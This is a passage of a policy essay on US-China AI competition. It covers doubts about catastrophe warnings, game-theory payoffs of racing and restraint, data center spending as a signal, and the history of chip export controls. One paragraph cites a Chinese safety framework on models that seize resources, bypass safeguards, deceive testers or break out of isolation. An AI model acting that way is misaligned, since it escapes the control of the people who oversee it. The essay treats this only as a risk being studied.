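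Warnings of catastrophe could still serve a different tactic, which is to encourage Americans to slow down alone. Some Chinese-language commentators think China would benefit. After the midterm elections gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, HK01's *US AI Suffers a Fatal Political Blow*, a Hong Kong commentary, described the expected American restrictions as a rare chance for China to catch up or overtake. But if Beijing wanted to spread fear in America, the foreign ministry would hardly have objected to it. Beijing also doesn't seem to have attached demands to its warnings. CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, says China has yet to set out a clear agenda for the AI dialogue with the United States.

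Chinese concern about control seems sincere, because it built up before the summit and appears in technical documents that few foreigners read. Sheehan told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that loss of control was more prominent in the 2025 version of China's AI safety framework than in the 2024 one. According to Zheng Youde's *How China and the US Can Cooperate to Prevent AI "Loss of Control"* (2026), version 3.0 covers models that acquire resources without authorization, bypass safeguards, deceive testers or break out of isolation. Chinese doubts seem to concern the remedy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compares AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't prevented innovation, and says AI is an engineered system rather than a force of nature. Zheng also suspects that American companies may use safety warnings to strengthen their competitive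 position, since they keep racing while they issue them, but he admits this doesn't prove they are creating panic on purpose.

Domestic politics gives the party another reason to stress control. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing has a more immediate fear than rogue AI, that people will use the technology to tear society apart. On this reading, "controllable" AI means AI that doesn't threaten the party's rule, and the risk of extinction is one more reason to supervise it. The party also wants the growth it expects from AI, which would explain why its warnings never end in a call to slow down.

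There is less evidence of industry lobbying in China. Companies there have an obvious interest in avoiding a slowdown, and jacquesthibs reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But Leia Wang says that many Chinese firms agree that governments must regulate AI. Chinese developers also use safety as a selling point. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they have promoted open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect them.

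### Telling the explanations apart

Public statements can't settle the question, because a government that was pretending would say the same things as one that wasn't. But the four explanations predict different behavior apart from what governments say.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Bargaining tactic | Officials worry more in private than in public (or less, if they profess fear), and the message reaches the rival with a demand attached |
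| Sincere doubt | Secret assessments match public statements, and safety budgets stay small even where the rival can't see them |
| Domestic politics | The tone follows polls and elections, and differs between audiences at home and abroad |
| Industry lobbying | Officials change their position when the companies close to them do |

Trump's softer tone in November is a poor test of the explanations, because at least three of them predict it. His party had just lost the midterms, he was about to meet Xi, and concern about AI had been growing for months. September was a better test of whether lobbying explains his position, because the heads of leading companies changed theirs and he didn't follow.

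A serious accident would also help show whether a government's doubts about the danger are sincere. A sincere doubter should become more worried, while a government that was only pretending to be calm would have no new reason to worry in private and might quietly become more careful. So far the accidents have involved American companies, so Chinese officials can easily blame them on American carelessness. If a Chinese system did something similar and officials still called it a loss of control, their concern would look more genuine. If they censored the news, that would suggest the warnings were mainly meant for use against the United States, though a government that cared about both safety and its reputation might do the same.

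The best evidence is usually private and may take years to appear. Historians know about Nixon's madman theory because his chief of staff wrote about it after both men had left office.

### When the pretense requires real neglect

Nixon could raise the nuclear alert and lower it again without making the weapons any more destructive. During his last months in office, when he was drinking heavily, officials took steps to ensure that nobody would automatically obey a launch order from him. The danger he wanted others to see could therefore be larger than the actual danger.

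A government that wants to seem unafraid of an AI catastrophe has less room to do this. Words alone won't convince a skeptical rival, and a rival that saw thorough testing, large safety teams and delayed releases would conclude that the government was afraid. The most convincing way to appear not to care about safety is to neglect it, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

This can make winning worse than yielding. Suppose A persuades B to hold back and races alone, with a catastrophe still worth −20. If careful work keeps the chance of catastrophe at 5%, A's average payoff is 2.8. If A has to abandon that work to be believed, and the chance rises to 15%, the average falls to 0.4. Yielding would have been worth 2, setting aside any danger from B's project. A gains by the tactic only if the chance of catastrophe stays below about 8.3% without the careful work.

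B also faces the greater danger. It may yield when it sees A racing carelessly, but it may instead sabotage A's project, as MAIM's supporters expect.

A government could try to avoid this by dismissing the danger in public while quietly guarding against it. The United States has done some of this, though perhaps not deliberately. In June 2026, three months before he called the AI threat a hoax, Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine frontier models if companies agreed, and industry leaders made further safety commitments in September. But Beijing can read about these measures, which weakens any impression of indifference. American laboratory directors can also read Trump's posts. When the president calls the danger a hoax, they have less reason to expect trouble from the government if they cut their safety budgets, whatever he privately thinks.

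A leader who pretends not to fear a catastrophe may also stop fearing it. Kahn worried that after a few rounds of chicken "the hypothetical danger of war may look less real" than the gains and prestige at stake. The problem is worse with AI because the danger is already easy to doubt. A government that had started out pretending would then see no reason to resume its safety work once its rival gave way.

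## Data center spending as a signal of resolve

A president risks little by calling the danger of AI a hoax, but data centers cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival might take the spending more seriously than the speeches, as evidence that a country will keep racing. Whether the rival should do so depends on who is spending the money and what the data centers would be worth if the country stopped racing.

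### How much companies plan to spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks what the four largest American builders tell investors about their capital spending for 2026:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
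| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. But the four companies together spent 84% more that quarter than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

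They have also promised to spend much more later. Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian report based on Bloomberg's figures, puts the future obligations of these four companies and Oracle at about $3.2 trillion. Leases that haven't started yet make up $1.3 trillion of that, and some of Meta's run for 30 years. The total includes a few things unrelated to AI infrastructure, such as content licenses.

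OpenAI's commitments are harder to pin down. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July the projection had risen to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), though this may cover more kinds of infrastructure. In November an analyst at the research firm Bernstein added up the contracts OpenAI had disclosed and got $614 billion by 2030, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻*. These sums overlap with those in the table because OpenAI rents much of its computing power from Microsoft and Amazon.

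Chinese companies have announced much less. Alibaba's plan for more than $53 billion would be only about a quarter of Amazon's 2026 budget even if Alibaba spent it all in one year. The Chinese state also pays for computing through state banks, state-owned telecom companies and local governments, so a reliable total is hard to find. Data center spending may also understate what China could do, since China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to an April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

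### Which costs bind a country to race

A data center involves all four kinds of costly signal described in a 2023 study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, on how governments and companies can signal their intentions in AI. Following the political scientist Kai Quek, the study added installment costs and reducible costs to tying hands and sinking costs. Installment costs fall due later, whatever the sender does in the meantime. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover some of them depending on what it does next.

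| Kind of cost | CSET's example | In a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public commitments to test AI models | Losses that follow only if the country stops racing |
| Sunk costs | Large investments in testing facilities | Money already spent on buildings and chips |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems | Rent and power contracts for future years |
| Reducible costs | Investment in more interpretable models | Building costs that later sales of computing recover |

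CSET's examples are mostly ways to reassure others, but a country that wants its rival to yield needs to look determined. Installment costs don't commit a country to racing any more than sunk costs do, because it pays them whether it races or holds back. Reducible costs can commit it to racing if it recovers more of its money by racing than by holding back.

Suppose A has already paid for equipment that will be worth 3 to it if it races. The payoff table then depends on how much of that value would survive if A restrained. (The purchase price is left out because it is the same in every cell.)

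| Outcome | No value survives | Half survives | All survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| A restrains, B races | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| A races, B restrains | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the equipment is useless except for racing, A races even when B does, because racing gives it 3 and yielding gives it 2. If the equipment earns the same amount either way, A yields to a racing B, as it would without the equipment. The equipment commits A to racing only if restraint would destroy more than 2 of the equipment's value, which here means that less than a third of the value would survive. If half would survive, A would lose 1.5 by restraining. That isn't enough to make A race when B is certain to race, but A would yield only if it thought the chance of B racing was above five in six, instead of one in three.

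Most of the big companies' data centers seem closer to the right-hand column. In the third quarter of 2026, sales from Microsoft's Azure cloud service grew 48% and Google's cloud sales more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Many customers rent computing power for ordinary business. If a government stopped companies from training more powerful models but let them keep selling existing ones, much of this income would continue.

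OpenAI's income probably depends more on the race than the cloud companies' income does. Stan reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, which seems hard to achieve without better models. A halt would also hurt the cloud companies that rent computing power to OpenAI, so some of their income depends on the race too.

Equipment also commits a country less as it ages. Alphabet puts about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last about six years. The rest goes into data centers, whose parts last from seven to 40 years but are easier to use for something else. If equipment useful only for racing started out worth 3 and lost value evenly over six years, its value would fall below 2 after two years, and A could yield again. To stay committed this way, a country would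 have to keep buying new chips.

### What a rival can learn from the spending

Spending is good evidence of a government's resolve only if a less determined government would have spent less. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a one in four chance that Washington is determined to race whatever China does, and that otherwise Washington would yield. China races, because one in four is below the one in three threshold above which it should yield. If a data center boom were twice as likely under a determined government, seeing one would raise Beijing's estimate to 40%, and China should yield. But if American companies would have built just as much under either kind of government, Beijing's estimate should stay at one in four.

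The second case is closer to the truth, because companies decide how much to build and expect to make money. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that Amazon's cloud business could become a trillion-dollar business within ten years. Fitzgerald found no mentions of superintelligence in what Amazon and Google told investors that quarter. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so the cut is not evidence about anyone's resolve.

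The government matters because it can make building easier or harder. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says that Trump had spent months trying to persuade Americans to let the industry build. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that public and private messages can be a powerful signal when combined. In September 2026 the two conflicted, because Trump and the heads of three leading AI companies disagreed about slowing down.

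Shareholders complicate the signal further. In late October Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount after its quarterly results, wiping out nearly $500 billion of market value. The Business Times attributes the falls in technology shares partly to the cost of AI and partly to slowing growth in older businesses such as advertising. Alphabet and Amazon kept their spending plans anyway, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. Any determination this shows is the companies' rather than the US government's. Executives at Alphabet and Meta are unusually hard to overrule because the founders control most of the votes. At other companies, investors could force a change of plan, and Washington would have no say in it.

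Beijing also has to work out what the money is buying. Satellite images can show a data center but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Hickey (2024) similarly argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that it is difficult to tell what another state intends by developing general-purpose models, because companies and armies can use the same ones.

Even the size of a commitment may be unclear. A Chinese analyst trying to judge OpenAI's resolve could put its commitments anywhere from $600 billion to $856 billion. Bernstein's estimate assumes that every project goes ahead on schedule, so delays and cancellations could reduce the total. The payments aren't fixed either, since OpenAI generally owes money only as the computing power becomes available. Its agreement with the cloud company CoreWeave has a ceiling of $22.4 billion but no guaranteed minimum.

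Some evidence suggests that each side treats the other's companies as part of the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had become better than any human at the board game Go. The researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. They were reacting to DeepMind's abilities rather than its spending, so the study shows only that Beijing might view Microsoft's or Amazon's data centers the same way.

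The Cipher Brief article argues that Washington makes the same mistake about China, treating companies that compete for customers as a single state-directed effort. Zhipu gets over 60% of its revenue from setting up AI for businesses, and MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. But the article also describes American companies' capital spending as part of a "wartime footing". If an American writer who wants less confrontation can describe private investment this way, Chinese officials may well do so too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly calls corporate efforts to build superintelligence "AI Manhattan Projects".

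The clearest example of treating a rival's spending as evidence of intent comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. As Roussel and colleagues describe, it cited Alibaba's investment as a reason why the United States shouldn't adopt a moratorium on its own, because doing so would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A commitment tactic is supposed to have the opposite effect. The institute's argument makes more sense if it doesn't see the rivalry as a game of chicken, in which case Chinese spending can only encourage American spending.

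Neither government has publicly given the other's spending as a reason to hold back.

### Data centers as hostages

A large data center is hard to move or hide, so a rival can threaten to destroy it. Schelling wrote about the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which each ruler made his promises believable by leaving someone he valued in the other's power. Expensive data centers could similarly make a country's promises more believable, even though it built them for its own benefit.

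In the earlier MAIM example, successful sabotage left A with 2, and A did better to restrain itself if it thought the chance of successful sabotage was above one in two. If A also has data centers that earn 3 from ordinary services whether or not it races, and successful sabotage would destroy that income too, then racing while B holds back is worth 7 if the sabotage fails and 2 if it succeeds. Restraint is worth 6, so A now does better to restrain itself if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above one in five.

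Equipment that is useful only for racing has the opposite effect. Restraint is then worth 3, so A should race unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above four in five. A country that has built such equipment is therefore harder to deter than one whose data centers have other uses.

Like any threat, B's threat to attack A's data centers works only if they are safe when A shows restraint. Otherwise A might hurry to finish its project before an attack. The threat also has to be credible. Attacking data centers that serve banks and hospitals would look like an attack on the civilian economy, and the United States might retaliate as if it were one. A more useful data center would therefore be a greater loss to A, but also more dangerous for B to attack.

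Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to place AI infrastructure far from cities, which would presumably make sabotage less deadly and therefore make threats of it more believable. But companies choose sites mainly for cheap land and electricity, and they are building many data centers in the same places, which would give an attacker fewer places to target. Texas has about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate cited in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

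### The cost of stopping

So far, data center spending looks like a poor commitment, because companies are paying for it and most of what they build would still be useful after a halt. But a halt could cause losses well beyond those companies, and a government that feared those losses might be unable to order one. The spending could therefore tie Washington's hands as a deliberate commitment would, even though nobody designed it to.

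The losses have spread as the companies have run out of spare cash. In the first nine months of 2026, the four largest builders generated $498 billion from their operations and spent $496.7 billion on capital investment, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had $144.3 billion left over. They are now turning to outside investors. In the same nine months, they and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Alphabet and Meta plan to raise another $180 billion between them by selling securities.

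Smaller data center operators are more fragile. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, explains that lenders have accepted AI chips as collateral although the chips' resale value fluctuates. If a government ordered a halt and demand for chips fell, operators would lose income just as their collateral lost value, and lenders would lose money too. The Bernstein analyst also thinks operators with expensive financing are more at risk than the big cloud companies.

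The wider economy might suffer as well. Data & Society cites an estimate that, during one stretch of the boom, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% without such investment. Such estimates probably overstate the dependence, because some of the money and workers would have gone to other uses. Still, a president who ordered a halt might be blamed for a recession, and that could be a larger penalty than the one for breaking a promise to keep racing. The Washington defense think tank CNAS (2026) warns that the government may be less able to protect national security if an AI provider becomes "too big to fail".

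These exit costs have two advantages over a president's vow. Beijing can read about the debts in company accounts, and the costs also bind the president's successor, who would inherit the data centers and the debts. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that theories of signaling usually assume a state's intentions stay the same, although leaders change.

The penalty for stopping may not be large, however. A halt to training more powerful models wouldn't necessarily close data centers, and the government could compensate lenders or rescue companies. Investors might even welcome a limit on spending. In October the shares of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell, while those of Microsoft, which had kept its spending in check, were almost unchanged. Microsoft's cloud results were also strong, so this is only weak evidence that investors wanted restraint.

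Voters have given a stronger sign that a halt might be popular. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centers in November's midterm elections, partly because of concerns about electricity costs and local control. The industry won only one of 41 local contests, although counts differ and some results were not final. Democrats who campaigned partly on pausing construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

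These voters mostly objected to nearby buildings and higher bills, not to the race with China, and analysts expect tighter rules or a move to other states instead of broad bans. But voters might still reward a president for holding back, and a president who expected that would not be bound by fear of losing votes. That would weaken any claim that domestic politics forces the United States to race.

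Companies have responded by making cancellations less harmful to the public. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that two days after the elections, OpenAI promised "financial assurances" to protect other users of the electricity grid if it canceled or delayed a data center. OpenAI also repeated an earlier promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades its sites need. It presumably wanted to calm its critics, but the assurances would also make it a little easier for a government to stop construction, since households would lose less.

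Voters in Kansas approved a measure that ties officials' hands, though toward restraint. For ten years, it bans new data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

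## US chip export controls as commitments and as bargaining chips

Companies and voters have a large say in how many data centers the United States builds, but the federal government decides which AI chips may go to China. Most of those chips come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, Washington has tightened its restrictions on them several times and reversed itself several times.

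Export controls make it harder for China to race, whatever China thinks of American resolve, but they don't commit the United States to racing. China's response still depends partly on how long it expects a control to last. It can bargain if it thinks a president might lift the control. Otherwise, it can only find other suppliers or build its own chips.

### Why one control can't easily do both jobs

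Suppose a chip control benefits the United States by 2, because it slows Chinese AI, and harms China by 5. (These numbers are separate from the payoff table.) China restricts exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. Lifting that restriction would benefit the United States by 3 and harm China by 1. If the United States lifts its control in exchange for China lifting its restriction, the United States gains 1 and China gains 4.

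A president who would suffer a penalty of more than 1 for lifting the control won't make this deal. So the control can serve as a bargaining chip only if the penalty is below 1, and as a commitment only if it is above 1.

The size of the penalty also affects whether China retaliates. Suppose China has no rare-earth restrictions yet, but could introduce some that would make the United States lose 3 and China lose 1 for as long as they lasted. If Washington would lift its chip control to end them, China could avoid a loss of 5 while losing little itself. If Washington couldn't lift the control, China would take the loss from its own restrictions and gain nothing. A control that a president can trade away therefore gives the rival a reason to create something to trade for it. A fixed control removes that reason, but only if the rival believes it is fixed. If China retaliated anyway, the United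 States would lose 3 to keep a control worth 2, and it couldn't lift the control to end the loss.

Until late 2026, a president could reverse any of the chip controls without Congress, so any penalty for a reversal was political. The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also allows the Commerce Department to change its rules without first inviting public comment.

### Controls without a price, 2022 to early 2025

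The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced the first broad controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The bureau justified them by saying that China used such technology to develop nuclear and other weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

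*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, set a "presumption of denial" for most license applications, with exceptions for some foreign-owned factories in China. It listed nothing that China could do to have the controls lifted, and it provided for replacing them only if an international export control group adopted its own version. This looks like an attempt to deny China the technology, since a government that wants to bargain normally says what it wants in return. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022.

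Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the bureau changed how it measured performance so that these chips needed licenses too. It also restricted sales to other countries when the chips were for companies headquartered in China. Days later, China announced that it would require licenses to export some kinds of graphite, which battery makers need.

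In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use and of more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organizations to its list of restricted companies. It said it aimed to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and military AI. China responded the next day with a notice that, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), generally prohibited exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony with both civilian and military uses.

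President Biden is not known to have traded away any of these controls. His last major rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, went much further by requiring licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere. It exempted close allies and set quotas for most other countries. It also controlled the trained weights of some AI models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The rule was meant to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and trusted countries, and to stop China from getting chips through third countries.

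Companies had to comply with the rule by May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would rescind it, calling it too complex and bad for innovation. The administration isn't known to have received anything from China in return. The bureau didn't formally remove the rule until November 2026, when it wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced the rule.

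### The H20 and the price of a license

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 rule. Nvidia said the government worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

China introduced export controls on some rare earths that same month, mainly in response to new American tariffs. It also stopped exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford briefly closed a plant in Chicago.

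In late May, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after negotiators in London agreed that China would resume rare-earth exports. About two weeks later, Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant H20 licenses.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a negotiating chip. But Bessent had told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave a commercial reason, saying that American sales would stop the Chinese company Huawei from taking over the market. Pressure over rare earths probably affected the decision. It's harder to know whether anyone planned the trade in April, because officials who had given in to pressure would also prefer to say they were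 bargaining.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government hadn't published any rule to put it into effect.

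The seller pays a revenue share, so it isn't a concession by China. It also weakens the control as a commitment, because a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to allow more of them and will have trouble arguing that they endanger national security.

Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden ways of tracking or disabling its H20 chips and discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

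### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

The clearest exchange began in late September 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its affiliates rule. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the rule automatically extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by organizations on certain American lists. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) explains that the rule was meant to stop listed organizations from avoiding restrictions by buying through affiliates.

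On October 9 China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which also covered some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, and both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as an exchange.

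If the affiliates rule was a bargaining chip, it was a poor one, because it gained the United States little more than the removal of the retaliation it had helped to provoke. Much the same could be said of China's October controls, but they also showed that China could make Washington withdraw a measure within weeks, which its ban on gallium and germanium exports hadn't achieved under Biden.

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to extend their truce until January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the Chinese part of that extension. Each country's suspension of its restrictions expires unless renewed, so either government could restore its restrictions by doing nothing. This makes the threat to restore them more credible, since neither leader would have to order new action against the other's economy. A failure to agree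 on something unrelated, such as tariffs, could also bring the restrictions back.

National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* advises exporters that the rule's start date may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

### What happened to the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China couldn't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, buyers had to pass checks, and independent US laboratories had to test the chips.

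The government also imposed a 25% tariff on eligible H200s that entered the United States before going to China. It probably taxed the imports to get around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months on similar grounds. China made no obvious concession at the time, although the truce was still new and the White House had reason to protect it.

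*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more Chinese buyers had American licenses in July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Beijing's import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American license was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

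In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. A 25% tariff on all of that would have raised about $600 million, so revenue can hardly have been the main motive. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

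On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that this cast doubt on a licensing arrangement the two governments had negotiated. Huang had just resigned in a scandal over his relationship with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denied, and the company was under pressure from Congress. He returned as chief executive after 11 days, but Nvidia still told investors to expect no revenue from China.

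Although Chinese companies wanted the H200, their government restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic chips. This made the H200 less useful to Washington as a bargaining chip, because an export control gives little leverage if Beijing doesn't value its removal.

### The remote access rule

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there served Chinese customers.

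In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule requiring licenses for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also required licenses for most sales to five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion. The stated aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely to train advanced models that might help their armed forces or intelligence services. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies. (By "Super Intelligence" the bureau means AI in general.)

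The bureau will review license applications case by case, so the administration can still grant licenses in return for something. The rule also has an unusual origin. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced that it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. It also points out that the bureau had earlier told cloud companies that its rules didn't cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give the bureau more authority over remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could use both facts.

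The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't resolve the dispute. But on November 24 the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until January 27, 2027. A separate ban on exports to American military users remained in force.

China may have held back because it still hoped to influence the president. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who calls Trump "Xi's best option" and thinks new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. On this reading, China expects to gain more from a friendly president than from retaliation, which makes sense only if it believes he can soften the controls.

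### Why Washington reversed itself

The reversals could show that the US was always willing to negotiate the controls away, that a new administration wanted something different, or that Chinese pressure worked. There is evidence for each explanation in some of the reversals.

| Reversal | Who introduced the control | Chinese pressure at the time | What Washington gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | Biden | Rare-earth licensing, with no known link | Nothing known from China |
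| H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Trump | Rare-earth licensing | Magnets, then a promised 15% of revenue |
| Affiliates rule suspended, November 2025 | Trump | Wider rare-earth controls | Suspension of those controls |
| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Biden | No new measure during the truce | A 25% tariff |

Any president could legally have traded the controls away, but in practice they were not always negotiable. Biden kept adding to them while China complained and restricted its own exports. Even under Trump, some controls survived every negotiation. Nvidia once asked to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, and the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment also remained.

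A change in US aims best explains the end of the diffusion rule, which mostly affected countries other than China, and much of the decision to allow H200 sales to China. But it can't explain why the same administration restricted the H20 in April and approved it in July. Chinese pressure explains that reversal better, and it explains the suspension of the affiliates rule best of all. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped win approval for both chips, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had good access to the president.

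Chinese pressure seems to have worked on recent additions to the controls whose removal left the older ones largely in place. It didn't prevent the remote access rule, even though China could have ended its rare-earth suspension. Beijing might reasonably conclude that it can bargain over the newest restriction but not over access to the best chips. That limit may not last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump suggested around the time of the Shenzhen summit that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years.

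### Denial or trade

Supporters of denial argue that computing power is one of the few things China needs and cannot easily replace. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar says that America's best chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the remote access rule "sets everyone back in China". Companies don't usually exaggerate their own difficulties to investors, so this is fair evidence that the chips matter. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* cites research that found patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the research is right, the chips were worth the trouble of obtaining, but the controls did not fully block access to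 them.

The argument for trade is that denying China American technology pushes it to do without that technology. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), citing a law he voted for in 1998. The law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He thinks the same is happening with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

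The disagreement depends partly on what China would do if it could buy chips freely. In the earlier example, China lost 5 from the control. If building a domestic chip industry costs 3 and removes that loss, China should build one if it thinks the control is more than 60% likely to last. China therefore has the strongest reason to build its own industry when it believes the control will last, and lifting the control might in theory weaken that reason.

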